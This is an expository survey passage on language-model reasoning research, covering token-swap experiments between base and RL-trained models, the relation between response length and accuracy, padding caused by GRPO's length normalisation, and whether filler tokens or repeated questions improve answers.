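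### Borrowing a few tokens

Three studies from 2026 swapped tokens instead of changing hidden states. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RL, one using SimpleRL and the other DAPO. At each position, they measured how much each version's next-token probabilities differed from the base model's. The difference was close to zero at over 98% of positions for SimpleRL and over 83% for DAPO. A version trained by imitation differed from the base model at many more positions, throughout the response.

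They then generated text with the base model, but took the next token from the RL model wherever the difference exceeded a threshold. The counts below exclude swaps where both models gave the same token.

| Test and RL method | Tokens swapped per response | Base (%) | With swaps (%) | RL model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2 | over 25 | 25.5 |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2 | over 44 | 44.8 |
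| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3 | over 14 | 12.7 |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | 230 (6.5%) | 5.0 | over 33 | 32.0 |

The reverse swap had just as strong an effect. When the SimpleRL model wrote the response, about 29 tokens from the base model were enough to lower its 2024 AIME score to the base model's level. Most of these tokens looked reasonable, and a reader might have considered them interchangeable with the originals.

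At the positions where the models differed most, the RL model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. In that sense, the RL model's choices were already available to the base model. But three options at each of 38 positions make 3³⁸ combinations, more than a billion billion. Many of those may lead to a correct answer, but a model can rank a good token in its top three at every position and still be unlikely to choose well at all 38.

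### Help from a larger model

Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, gave a much smaller model a much stronger helper. Qwen3-0.6B-Base wrote the response, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model took over for one token at a time. The trigger was the cross-entropy between the two models' predictions:

s = −Σ p_base(v) log p_reasoning(v)

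The sum runs over every token v. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the reasoning model gives the same probabilities, s is 0.33. If it reverses them, s is 2.08. The larger model took over when s was high both in absolute terms and compared with its values at the tokens just before.

Accuracy and pass@8 are averages over six mathematics tests, in percent:

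| Version | Accuracy | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 13.0 | 36.0 |
| With 25% of tokens replaced at random | 26.4 | 55.2 |
| With the first 25% of tokens replaced | 25.7 | 58.4 |
| With about 4% replaced at high s | 29.1 | 61.4 |
| With about 13% replaced at high s | 52.4 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B reasoning model | 43.4 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-8B reasoning model | 78.1 | 87.3 |

The controls show that position matters, because replacing 4% of tokens in the right places helped more than replacing 25% at random. But the headline figures make the base model look more capable than the evidence supports. Shen and colleagues report 91% recovery with 4% of tokens replaced, but they measure this by pass@8, and by ordinary accuracy the recovery is 53%. With 13% replaced, the recovery is 157%, since the hybrid outscored the reasoning model of its own size. A recovery above 100% can't come only from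 eliciting what reasoning training would have brought out, and some of the ability came from a model 13 times as large.

Planning words, such as those that set up an approach, made up 1.9% of the base model's text but a third of the tokens the larger model supplied. Shen and colleagues also found that s tends to be high where the base model is uncertain. This is partly due to the formula, because cross-entropy includes the base model's own uncertainty. If both models gave two tokens probability 0.5 each, they would agree perfectly, yet s would be 0.69, about twice its value in the example where they agreed on 0.9 and 0.1.

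They also tested Llama-3.1-8B with its distilled version. Steering vectors had recovered 3.5% on MATH500 for this pair, while replacing about 20% of the tokens recovered 91% of the pass@8 gap. The measures differ, but it appears that the vectors had failed to make Llama produce the distilled model's words, and that Llama could continue a solution well once it had them.

### Where to intervene and what to write

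Zhang and colleagues, whose AIME test of power sampling appeared earlier, came closest to separating the moment of a decision from its content. Their base model was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the helper was the same model after RL, so no larger model was involved. Whenever the two models' most probable tokens differed, the program used the RL model's. Otherwise it sampled from the base model. On 120 AIME problems, with 16 responses to each, they measured:

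| Version | Pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00 |
| Base model starting with "Alright" | 13.23 |
| The same, with its own most probable token wherever the models differ | 14.74 |
| RL model's token wherever the models differ, about 4% of tokens | 18.44 |
| RL model | 19.32 |

Every response in the fourth version also began with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word, which alone recovered 35% of the RL gain. The later swaps added another 5.2 points. The third version chose positions by the same rule but used the base model's own most likely token, and it added only 1.5 points. Knowing where to intervene therefore accounts for 1.5 of the 5.2 points, and the other 3.7 required the RL model's tokens.

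The base model's uncertainty helps to locate these positions. Zhang and colleagues found that its confidence can be used to rank the places where RL changes the predictions most. Shen and colleagues report that a trigger based only on the base model's uncertainty recovers most of the larger model's pass@8 with few replacements. Choosing the right continuation seems to be harder than finding these positions.

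The RL model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model. But when Zhang and colleagues imitated this habit by forcing "Wait" into the base model's responses after certain section breaks, its score fell from 10.00% to 4.48%. In successful responses to problems the base model had never solved, only 2.6% of the swaps were opening words, pauses such as "Wait", or the prefix "Re", while three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording. Shen and colleagues found a different share of planning words, partly because they counted only the sharpest disagreements and classified tokens differently.

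Venhoff and colleagues' "when" includes the kind of step as well as its position, since their reasoning model picks both. The forced "Wait" doesn't refute their claim, because a fixed rule can't judge whether a check would help. Zhang and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would keep only the RL model's reflective words, at the positions it chose, and compare them with a rule that inserts such words equally often. If well-placed checks alone recovered much of the gain, that would support the idea that RL teaches timing.

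The hybrids show that a base model can write most of a correct solution, but not that it could have solved the problem without help. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the base model supplied 96% of the tokens, including nearly all the routine algebra, but each token from the reasoning model can reflect an assessment of the whole solution so far. If the helper supplied every token, the hybrid would recover 100% of the gap, and its score would measure only the helper's ability. A hybrid's score therefore counts as elicitation only if the helper can't supply the solution itself. To meet this condition, one could replace QwQ with a small classifier trained to predict the next kind of step from the base model's hidden states, and test the hybrid on problems the classifier couldn't solve without the base model.

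## Whether longer answers are better reasoned

Methods that bring out reasoning in a base model usually make its responses longer, and so does RL. Yet among the responses of any one model, the long ones tend to be wrong more often. Liu and colleagues found both patterns when they gave 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base and to its RL-trained version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. These are the average response lengths, in characters:

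| Responses | DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 |
| Incorrect | 1,039 | 8,206 |

RL made correct responses eight times as long, and the resulting model, R1-Zero, correctly answered most of the questions the base model had got wrong. But in both models, wrong responses were about 1.7 times as long as right ones. These patterns could both occur if training makes a model write more on every question and harder questions also lead to longer responses.

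### How hard questions distort the comparison

Suppose a model writes 100 responses to easy questions and 100 to hard ones. This invented table shows how many are correct:

| Questions | Short responses | Long responses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Hard | 4 of 20 (20%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All | 76 of 100 (76%) | 43 of 100 (43%) |

Long responses are more accurate than short ones on both easy and hard questions. They look 33 points worse in the combined figures because most of them are responses to hard questions. Difficulty is a confounder that affects both length and accuracy, so it makes the two correlated even if writing more does no harm.

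Models write more on harder questions, even when they answer correctly. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) sampled ten responses per question from the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model and from DeepScaleR, which was trained from it with reinforcement learning. DeepScaleR averaged 1,691 tokens on MATH questions that both models always answered correctly, and 2,833 on those that only DeepScaleR always answered correctly.

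### Length and accuracy across whole tests

Several well-known results on length combine easy and hard questions in this way. Hochlehnert and colleagues sorted each model's responses to six mathematics tests by length and found that longer ones were more often wrong, especially above 10,000 tokens. The pattern also held for responses that finished well within the limit, so truncation wasn't the only reason. It was stronger in RL-trained models than in those trained by imitation, and only slight in the Qwen2.5-Math base models. But the six tests range from easy MATH500 problems to the AIME, so difficulty could explain much of the pattern. Hochlehnert and colleagues suggest using length as a warning sign of a failed response, which works whether or not length causes the failure.

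Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, took three responses from each of four reasoning models to 150 MATH500 problems and split each model's responses into ten equal groups by length. These are the accuracies for two of the models, in percent:

| Group | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-30B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (shortest) | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| 2 | 91.1 | 100.0 |
| 3 | 93.3 | 88.9 |
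| 4 | 93.3 | 77.8 |
| 5 | 84.4 | 75.6 |
| 6 | 84.4 | 75.6 |
| 7 | 84.4 | 71.1 |
| 8 | 80.0 | 75.6 |
| 9 | 62.2 | 68.9 |
| 10 (longest) | 44.4 | 84.4 |

Zhai and colleagues call the relationship between length and accuracy in Qwen3 "essentially flat". It is flatter than R1's, but accuracy still fell by 31 points between the second group and the ninth. The recovery in the longest group is seven more correct responses out of 45, which could come from three or four problems.

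They suggest that a long response from R1 is a sign of struggle, while Qwen3 writes at length by habit. That may be right, but the length limit of 8,192 tokens complicates the comparison. R1's longest group averaged 4,525 words, and a mathematical text of that length could come close to the limit, so some of those responses may have been cut off before the answer. (Qwen3's longest group has a published average of 8,898 words, which would not normally fit within the limit at all.)

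### Several answers to one question

Comparing responses to the same question holds its difficulty fixed. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, did this with 20 responses per question from each of four reasoning models, leaving out any that had not finished thinking within 32,768 tokens. These are average scores on the 2024 AIME, the 2025 AIME and the February 2025 HMMT, in percent, when they always picked the shortest, a random or the longest chain of thought:

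| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-49B | 63.4 | 47.7 | 28.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1 | 68.9 | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.3 | 78.2 | 58.9 |

The longest chain did far worse than the shortest in every case, by up to 34.5 points. The shortest chain's advantage over a random one was smaller and less consistent. On the 2025 AIME, QwQ scored higher with random chains (72.3%) than with its shortest ones (66.7%). The models still used more tokens on harder questions. Nemotron averaged 5,700 tokens on the third of questions that were easiest for it and 16,600 on the hardest third.

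The shortest response isn't always the best for smaller models either. Of Su and colleagues' ten responses, R1-Distill did best with the second shortest on MATH and the fourth shortest on GSM8K. DeepScaleR did best with the shortest on MATH and the second shortest on GSM8K.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, found that response length mattered mainly on questions that Qwen3 models answered correctly between 25% and 75% of the time. They compared each response's length with the average length of correct responses to the same question, and accuracy peaked near that average. Part of the peak may come from this method. For example, if a question has only two correct responses, both lie within one standard deviation of their average length, so any response further from it must be wrong.

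A response can also be long because the model makes an early mistake, reaches a result that doesn't fit and starts again, perhaps several times. Deleting the extra text wouldn't correct the original mistake. Hassid and colleagues counted words that often mark a change of direction, such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively". R1-Distill-Qwen-32B used an average of 352 in wrong responses and 95 in correct ones. Longer responses naturally contain more of these words, but in nearly every comparison between responses of similar length, the correct ones still had fewer.

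Changing the instructions is closer to an experiment, because the researcher decides which responses will be long. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) used several system prompts to get answers of different lengths to the same questions. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B made the fewest errors on GSM8K and MATH500 at an intermediate length, and DeepSeek-V3 showed the same pattern. However, a prompt that makes a model write more may also make it do something else, such as check its work.

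### The same plan at two lengths

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tried to hold the reasoning fixed as well as the question. They tested 25 models, using only text that each model had written itself:

1. They sampled many responses to each question at a temperature of 0.7.
2. They looked for pairs in which one response had at least 1.5 times as many tokens as the other.
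3. A separate language model read both responses with the numbers hidden and decided whether they followed the same plan. On GSM8K, a program first checked that the two responses combined the same arithmetic operations in the same way.
4. They subtracted the shorter responses' accuracy from the longer responses' accuracy.

Two responses can follow the same plan and still reach different answers, for instance because one contains a multiplication error. Only pairs with exactly one correct response affect the difference in accuracy. If only the longer response is correct in 12 of 400 pairs, and only the shorter one in 8, the longer responses are more accurate by (12 − 8) / 400, or one percentage point.

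Because the judge's decisions determine which pairs count, Wang and Reid repeated the MATH500 comparison with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. These are the differences in percentage points, with confidence intervals in brackets:

| Models | First judge | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.9 (1.0 to 2.7) | +3.2 (2.2 to 4.3) |
| Other reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
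| Non-reasoning models | +0.4 (−1.6 to 2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

The extra length made almost no difference to accuracy for reasoning models other than DeepSeek's, which included Qwen3, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and OpenThinker. For Qwen3-4B, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25 before Wang and Reid matched the plans and about zero afterwards. So the apparent harm from long answers seems to come mostly from the approaches the model took in them.

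DeepSeek's distilled models benefited from length as a group, though two of the five showed no significant gain individually. Other developers' models did not benefit, despite having the same base, teacher and training recipe. Changing the judge did not alter the finding for reasoning models. For non-reasoning models, length had no effect under the first judge and a small negative effect under the second, so Wang and Reid's description of the overall split as independent of the judge holds only for the reasoning models.

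On GSM8K, extra length helped some weaker models. Mistral-7B gained 7.9 points, and Qwen3-0.6B gained 4.6 with its thinking mode off. These models may skip steps when they write briefly, whereas a reasoning model's shorter response probably already contains every necessary step.

Wang and Reid had a language model label the purpose of the additional text, without telling it which response was right. Restating or elaborating a point was no more common when the longer response won than when it lost. But winning responses from DeepSeek's models more often included verifying a step or substituting the answer back into the problem, and verification was also more common in the wins of other reasoning models.

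The music problem shows why checking a result might help more than restating the problem. Restating that 834 students are two-thirds of the school adds nothing, but checking the wrong answer of 1,002 would expose the error, because two-thirds of 1,002 is 668. The bias vector that raised Qwen2.5-32B's score made the model do both, and Wang and Reid's finding suggests that the checks contributed more to the gain. But the evidence from their labels is correlational, since a model may be more likely to check a solution that is already going well.

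The matching probably also excludes responses that drop one approach and find a better one, because their plans no longer match those of short responses. The experiment is therefore good evidence that more words on the same approach rarely help a reasoning model, but it can't show whether extra length helps a model find the right approach. That may be how RL-trained models benefit from their long responses.

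### Longer examples and rewritten solutions

An earlier experiment seemed to show that length itself helps. Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to lengthen the worked examples in few-shot prompts. Their models were text-davinci-002, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all of which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. These are some of the scores, in percent:

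| Prompt | GSM8K | SingleEq | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written examples | 64.7 | 92.1 | 65.3 |
| Same, lengthened | 70.1 | 89.0 | 68.9 |
| Automatically written examples | 65.8 | 92.0 | 65.3 |
| Same, lengthened | 78.8 | 92.7 | 70.3 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 64.1 | 87.4 | 58.3 |
| Same, adding "you must think more steps" | 76.1 | 87.4 | 72.6 |

The lengthened hand-written examples did better on seven of eight test sets, and the lengthened automatic ones on six. Jin and colleagues say they added no new information, but they lengthened the examples in five ways: thinking about the key words, rereading the question, summarising progress, setting up an equation and verifying the answer. The last two are useful operations, and a model that imitates the examples will perform them on the new question.

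Jin and colleagues also conclude that the length of the reasoning matters more than its accuracy, because examples with mistakes still worked. But the mistakes were mild. One example contains the error 10 + 8 = 48, but the next sentence has the correct sum, 10 + 38 = 48. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh had already found that such errors do little harm on GSM8K.

Wang and Reid's second experiment used seven of the same eight test sets and varied the length of the solution to the question itself. One of four models wrote a solution, then either that model or Qwen3-32B wrote a short and a long version of it with the same calculations. Wang and Reid then hid the numbers, added "The answer is" and let the original model finish.

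According to the language-model judge, the longer version did better in 20 of 32 combinations of model and test. Wang and Reid report 25 of 32 because they count a combination if the longer version did better under either of two methods of checking the rewrites. Differences on arithmetic were typically 1 to 4 points. A few effects were much larger. Longer text raised OLMo-2-7B's score by 27.6 points on joining the last letters of words, but lowered Qwen3-30B's score by 20.6 points on coin-flip questions.

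Hiding the numbers gives the longer version an advantage, because a brief solution such as "6 + 8 = 14, 14 − 5 = 9" becomes a row of blanks and symbols, while the long one still describes someone buying toys and giving some away. Wang and Reid also ran a simpler test on GSM8K that left the numbers visible. They gave six models a correct solution with its last step removed. A version of about 19 words raised accuracy by between 5 and 73 points over answering directly. Expanding it to about 285 words added 33 points for Mistral-7B, which had reached 48% with the brief version, but only 2 for Qwen3-30B, which had reached 97%. Adding irrelevant text to the brief solution produced little or none of this further gain.

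A fuller explanation can help a weak model follow a solution, but most of the benefit comes from the few words that contain the calculations. In another test, Wang and Reid compressed a model's own 300-word solutions to about 27 words and detected no loss of accuracy on 300 problems. Jin and colleagues' larger gains from longer examples are compatible with this, because those examples also taught the model to check its answers and set up equations.

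### How training can produce padding

If much of a long response is unnecessary, something must have encouraged the model to write it. Liu and colleagues found one cause in GRPO, which divides the loss for each response by its length. Each token in response i therefore counts towards the update with weight

A_i / |o_i|

where A_i is the response's advantage and |o_i| is its number of tokens. Take two wrong responses, each with an advantage of −1. If the first has 100 tokens, training pushes down each token with a weight of 0.01. If the second has 1,000 tokens, the weight is only 0.001. Training therefore discourages each step of a long wrong answer less than each step of a short one. For correct answers it does the opposite, giving the tokens of short responses a stronger push upwards. Over many updates, this favours brief correct responses and long wrong ones.

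Liu and colleagues found that five open-source implementations of PPO, an older RL algorithm, use the same division as GRPO, even though PPO's formula doesn't call for it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it does no harm because every sequence has the same length.

They proposed a corrected version of GRPO, called Dr. GRPO, and compared the two on the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Responses grew longer with both methods while the reward was rising. After the improvement slowed, responses kept growing with GRPO but levelled off with Dr. GRPO, whose wrong answers on the test problems were also much shorter than GRPO's. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. It does show that growing response length during RL is poor evidence that the model is learning to reason more deeply.

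Zhai and colleagues argue that the reward also contributes to longer answers because it doesn't depend on length. In their mathematical model, a problem needs K successful steps, and each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p. With K = 1 and p = 0.5, a model succeeds 50% of the time if it stops after one attempt, 75% if it allows two, and 87.5% if it allows three. Another attempt always raises the chance of a reward, so no policy with a finite average length is optimal.

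This explains why such a reward doesn't discourage long responses, but it doesn't explain padding. In the model, restating and rechecking contribute nothing, so the reward doesn't favor them over real attempts. The model also assumes that extra steps never spoil a correct answer, though they sometimes do. The benefit of another attempt soon becomes tiny. In this example, the tenth adds about 0.1 percentage points.

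Rewarding length directly produces padding. In *To Think or Not to Think*, Qwen3 models trained with a bonus for longer responses wrote more, but they increasingly repeated themselves later in training. When Qwen3-4B was rewarded for brevity instead, its responses became shorter at first and then longer again, mainly because its wrong answers got longer.

### "Wait" and "aha" in a base model

Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base sometimes stopped to reconsider before any RL. With the R1 template, it sometimes wrote "Aha!" on finding a useful identity, or broke off with "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." DeepSeek had called this behavior an "aha moment" in R1-Zero and presented it as something that emerged during RL. R1-Zero did it more often than the base model, so RL seems to have strengthened an existing behavior.

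Responses from other base models also contained self-reflection, but in different words. Llama often wrote "think again", while Qwen2.5 tended to write phrases such as "double-check" and "recheck", probably because their pretraining data differed. Counting these phrases can be misleading. In one response, "check again" only meant trying the next number in a list. Liu and colleagues therefore counted a response only if both a keyword search and GPT-4o-mini identified self-reflection in it.

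They then tested whether responses with reflection were more accurate, using 100 responses from R1-Zero to each question on which it had reflected at least once in eight attempts. For nearly half of these questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without. A model may reflect more when it is already in difficulty, so this result doesn't show that reflection is useless. Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence that the word "Wait" alone doesn't help, because forcing it lowered a base model's AIME score in their experiment.

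The accuracy comparison concerns R1-Zero, and most other evidence on length also comes from trained models. Hassid, Su, Zhai and their colleagues all tested reasoning models, and Jin and colleagues used instruction-trained ones. Wang and Reid tested 25 models, including several non-reasoning ones such as Mistral-7B, but don't say whether these are base models. The only direct evidence about base models is DeepSeek-V3-Base's longer wrong answers and the slight pattern in Qwen2.5-Math, and problem difficulty could explain both.

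The advice to prefer short responses therefore doesn't apply to base models. A reasoning model's shortest chain on a contest problem still contains thousands of tokens, whereas a base model's shortest response is often a guess, like Olmo-3-7B's five-token answer to the music problem. When a base model does calculate, the calculation can be in the extra text that makes a response longer.

### A test for padding

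Zhai and colleagues measured padding by cutting a correct response short. They split it into N steps, stopped the model after each one and made it give a final answer. If k is the first step after which the answer is correct, the redundant share is

1 − k/N

The average was between 61% and 93% for four reasoning models on GSM8K and MATH500. In one response with 86 steps, the first step was enough, and the model spent the rest repeating itself and considering which kind of logarithm the question meant. Another response needed all 45 of its steps, because each one carried out part of a conversion between number bases.

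These percentages probably overstate the padding. The smallest possible k is 1, so a question the model could answer without reasoning counts as solved by the first step. Taking the first correct answer also counts lucky guesses, even if the model would change its answer one step later. When GPT-4o-mini read the partial responses instead, the redundant share fell to between 31% and 60%.

A fairer test for a base model would have three parts:

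1. The researcher cuts each response at several points, including before its first word, and samples several final answers at each point. The responses should include wrong ones, so that the test can detect checks that rescue a solution. The request for the answer should be one that the model handles well, such as Kojima and colleagues' second prompt.
2. The researcher finds the point after which accuracy stops rising. Anything beyond it is probably padding.
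3. For text before that point, the researcher deletes one kind of content at a time, such as restatements or checks, and lets the model continue from there. If accuracy stays the same, the deleted text was padding.

The third part is necessary because a sentence can be useful even if it doesn't make a correct answer more likely by itself. In an invented example, a model answers the music problem correctly 5% of the time with no text, 5% after restating the question and 60% after working out that one third of the school is 417 students. The restatement looks useless from these figures, but it is part of the reasoning if the model rarely finds the 417 without it.

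Padding is also much easier to find afterwards than to avoid while the model writes. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) reports that stopping each response at its first correct point would beat letting it run to the end, but that requires knowing the answer. Zhai and colleagues tried a rule that doesn't, stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the last number mentioned was the same in two consecutive steps. This removed 68% of the words, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5%, because R1 often repeats an intermediate result just before the final calculation.

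## Whether meaningless extra tokens help

Deleting part of a response removes both its content and positions at which the network could compute, and either loss could lower the score. Researchers separate the two effects by replacing the reasoning with filler tokens that are the same for every question, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100. If a model answers better after fifty dots than after none, the dots can't have helped by giving it information about the problem.

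### More calculations side by side

Fifty dots between the question and the answer give the network fifty more positions at which every layer can attend to the question and compute something. These computations run in parallel, and the answer position can then use all of their results.

Dots can't lengthen a chain of steps in which each step depends on the one before. A dot is the same token whatever the network has computed, so it carries no result back to the bottom layer. Suppose a network has 60 layers and each arithmetic operation takes ten of them. It can do six operations in a row before it answers, however many dots come first. If it writes down the sixth result, the next run starts with that number at the bottom layer and can do six more operations. Real networks don't divide their layers so neatly, but the same limit applies.

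*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) presents a problem designed so that extra dots can help a model solve it. The model sees a list such as 01, 10, 73, 27 and has to say whether any three entries add up to 00 when the first and second digits are summed separately and only the last digit of each sum is kept. Here 10, 73 and 27 do, since 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0. Four entries make six pairs, so with six dots the model can handle one pair at each dot. It adds the pair in one layer and checks in the next whether a third entry brings the total to 00. It can process all six pairs in parallel because none depends on another's result. At the answer position, the model then checks whether there was a match at any dot.

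A small model with 34 million parameters, trained on this problem, reached perfect accuracy with dots. Without them, its accuracy stayed low even after five times as many training steps. The difference grew as the lists got longer, up to 12 entries.

However, Pfau and colleagues explain that a transformer stays within TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, even with a very large number of dots (any polynomial in the input length). Researchers believe that some simple-looking problems lie outside this class, such as deciding whether a route connects two points in a network. The theorems on chain of thought showed that written steps can lift this limit.

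### Early failures and special training

Filler tokens did not help ordinary models in early tests. Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, found no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2, and Lanham and colleagues got a similar result with Claude that year.

The small model's training suggests why. Pfau and colleagues mixed examples containing dots with examples that wrote out every pair's sum in a fixed order, which showed the model a calculation it could split among the dots. When the written solutions adapted to each problem, with later steps depending on earlier ones, the model didn't learn to use dots effectively. Most solutions written by people are of this second kind, so training on ordinary text is a poor way to learn to use dots.

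In 2024, Goyal and colleagues added special "pause" tokens to a model's pretraining. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that this improved scores on several benchmarks, while adding the tokens only during fine-tuning gave mixed results.

Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, trained instruction-tuned models to write short sequences of invented tokens in place of a chain of thought. They report performance comparable to written reasoning while using up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens. But the model chooses each of these tokens, so a token can record an intermediate result in a code that people can't read. That makes serial computation possible again, so the method is closer to written reasoning than to adding meaningless tokens such as dots.

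### Two facts and fifty dots

More recent models benefit from filler without special training. Brauer and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which are instruction-tuned but haven't had RL to write long chains of thought. The prompt told the model to answer immediately, and its five solved examples contained filler too. One task asked for the sum of two atomic numbers, such as those of tungsten and carbon (74 + 6 = 80). These are the scores in percent:

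| Task | DeepSeek V3, no filler | DeepSeek V3, filler | Kimi K2, no filler | Kimi K2, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a given number | 54 | 72 | – | – |
| Sum of two facts | 21.1 | 24.1 | 27.3 | 35.6 |
| A letter in the name of a city or element | 61 | 70 | 69 | 75 |
| System of equations | 31.1 | 61.0 | 18.4 | 36.4 |

On the two-fact task, DeepSeek's score comes from using 50 dots as filler and Kimi's from counting to 50. DeepSeek's gain of 3.0 points is 45 questions out of 1,500. Filler corrected about 9% of DeepSeek's answers but made many right ones wrong. The scores seem to be the best over several lengths of filler, which slightly inflates the small gains. Kimi was tested on easier equations, so the last row doesn't show which model is better at them.

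Filler placed before the question didn't help. That fits the parallel explanation, since the computation at each position can use only the text up to that point, so the computation at dots before the question can't use the question.

The gain on the equations is more surprising, because it was the largest and the equations are the most serial of the four tasks. In one example, bec is 50, cad is twice bec minus 21, and the question asks for twice cad minus 29. The model has to go from 50 to 100, 79, 158 and then 129, while ignoring other variables. Since dots can't add sequential steps, the whole chain must already fit within the network's layers. Perhaps the extra positions make each step more reliable, or help the model keep track of which variable is which.

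### Reading the dots

Brauer and colleagues examined the hidden states at the filler positions with the logit lens. This method applies the network's final step to a hidden state from a middle layer, as if that layer were the last, to show which tokens the state makes most likely.

On the two-fact task, the first atomic number appeared at the first few dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both atomic numbers were usually readable but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

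A number that can be read from the network's stored state at the dots might still play no part in the answer. To test this, the researchers took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the stored state at the dots from the first question to the second. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th among the model's candidates for the next token, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. So the dots' contents influence the result, but the model usually doesn't depend on them entirely.

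They also compared dots with written steps on the equations. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order as when the model answered immediately, from lower to higher layers, but were spread over more positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This is a visual comparison on one task, but it is what we would expect if dots spread a single run over more positions while written tokens start new runs.

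### Repeating the question

A second way to add tokens without adding information is to print the question several times. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, compared this with counting. One test had 907 fairly easy competition problems and the other had generated arithmetic with five to seven operations. Every model saw ten solved examples and had to answer immediately. These are some of the scores, in percent:

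| Model | Competition, plain | Counting to 300 | Five copies | Arithmetic, plain | Counting to 100 | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 18.4 | 19.1 | 15.0 | 14.2 | 14.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2 | 30.4 | 29.8 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6 | 32.7 | 35.8 | 16.2 | 15.0 | 15.5 |

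Repetition was generally the more reliable of the two, especially for weaker models. One possible reason is that a model processes each word in the first copy using only the words before it. In the music problem, it processes "two-thirds" before it reaches 834 or the part that asks for the size of the school. In the second copy, it can use the full question at every word.

An average over models can be near zero even when some models gain over ten points, because others gain nothing or lose a lot. Across the 17 models that took both arithmetic tests, counting added 1.4 points on average and repetition added 4.6. Gemini 3 Pro accounts for much of that difference, because counting lowered its score from 53.2% to 31.8% while repetition raised it to 68.3%. Without that model, the averages are 2.9 and 3.9 points. On the competition problems, counting added an average of 2.4 points across all 17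 models and repetition added 2.9.

A reader of the post suggested that the prompt might make the model treat the question as one where accuracy matters. Greenblatt tested this with Opus 4.5. The model scored 45.8% when told there would be filler but given none, about the same as with the plain prompt. It scored 50.4% when given filler without an explanation, and 51.1% when told the filler was a distraction. For this model, at least, the gain came from the tokens themselves.

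### When the kind of filler matters

Dots, counting and lorem ipsum all worked about equally well as filler for Opus 4.5 on the competition problems. Other models are more sensitive to the type of filler. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested the instruction-tuned Qwen3-235B with 17 kinds of filler, including lists of animals, Fibonacci numbers and the word "pause" repeated.

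With ten solved examples in the prompt, every kind of filler helped the model count the variables in a piece of code. None helped with multi-step arithmetic, where its baseline score was only about 11%. On four-digit multiplication, the effect depended on the filler and the number of examples. Random numbers and the digits of pi lowered the score when the prompt had no examples and raised it when there were ten.

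The worst failures came from another model, Qwen3.5-397B. It scored 90.6% on multiplication with ten examples and no filler, but nearly zero when the filler was a list of animals, fruits or colours. With these lists it wrote very long responses instead of short answers, so the drop is weak evidence of how well it can multiply. Fibonacci numbers raised its score by 1.5 points. The baseline was also unstable, as the model scored 99.3% without filler when Baherwani and colleagues used an online service instead of running it themselves.

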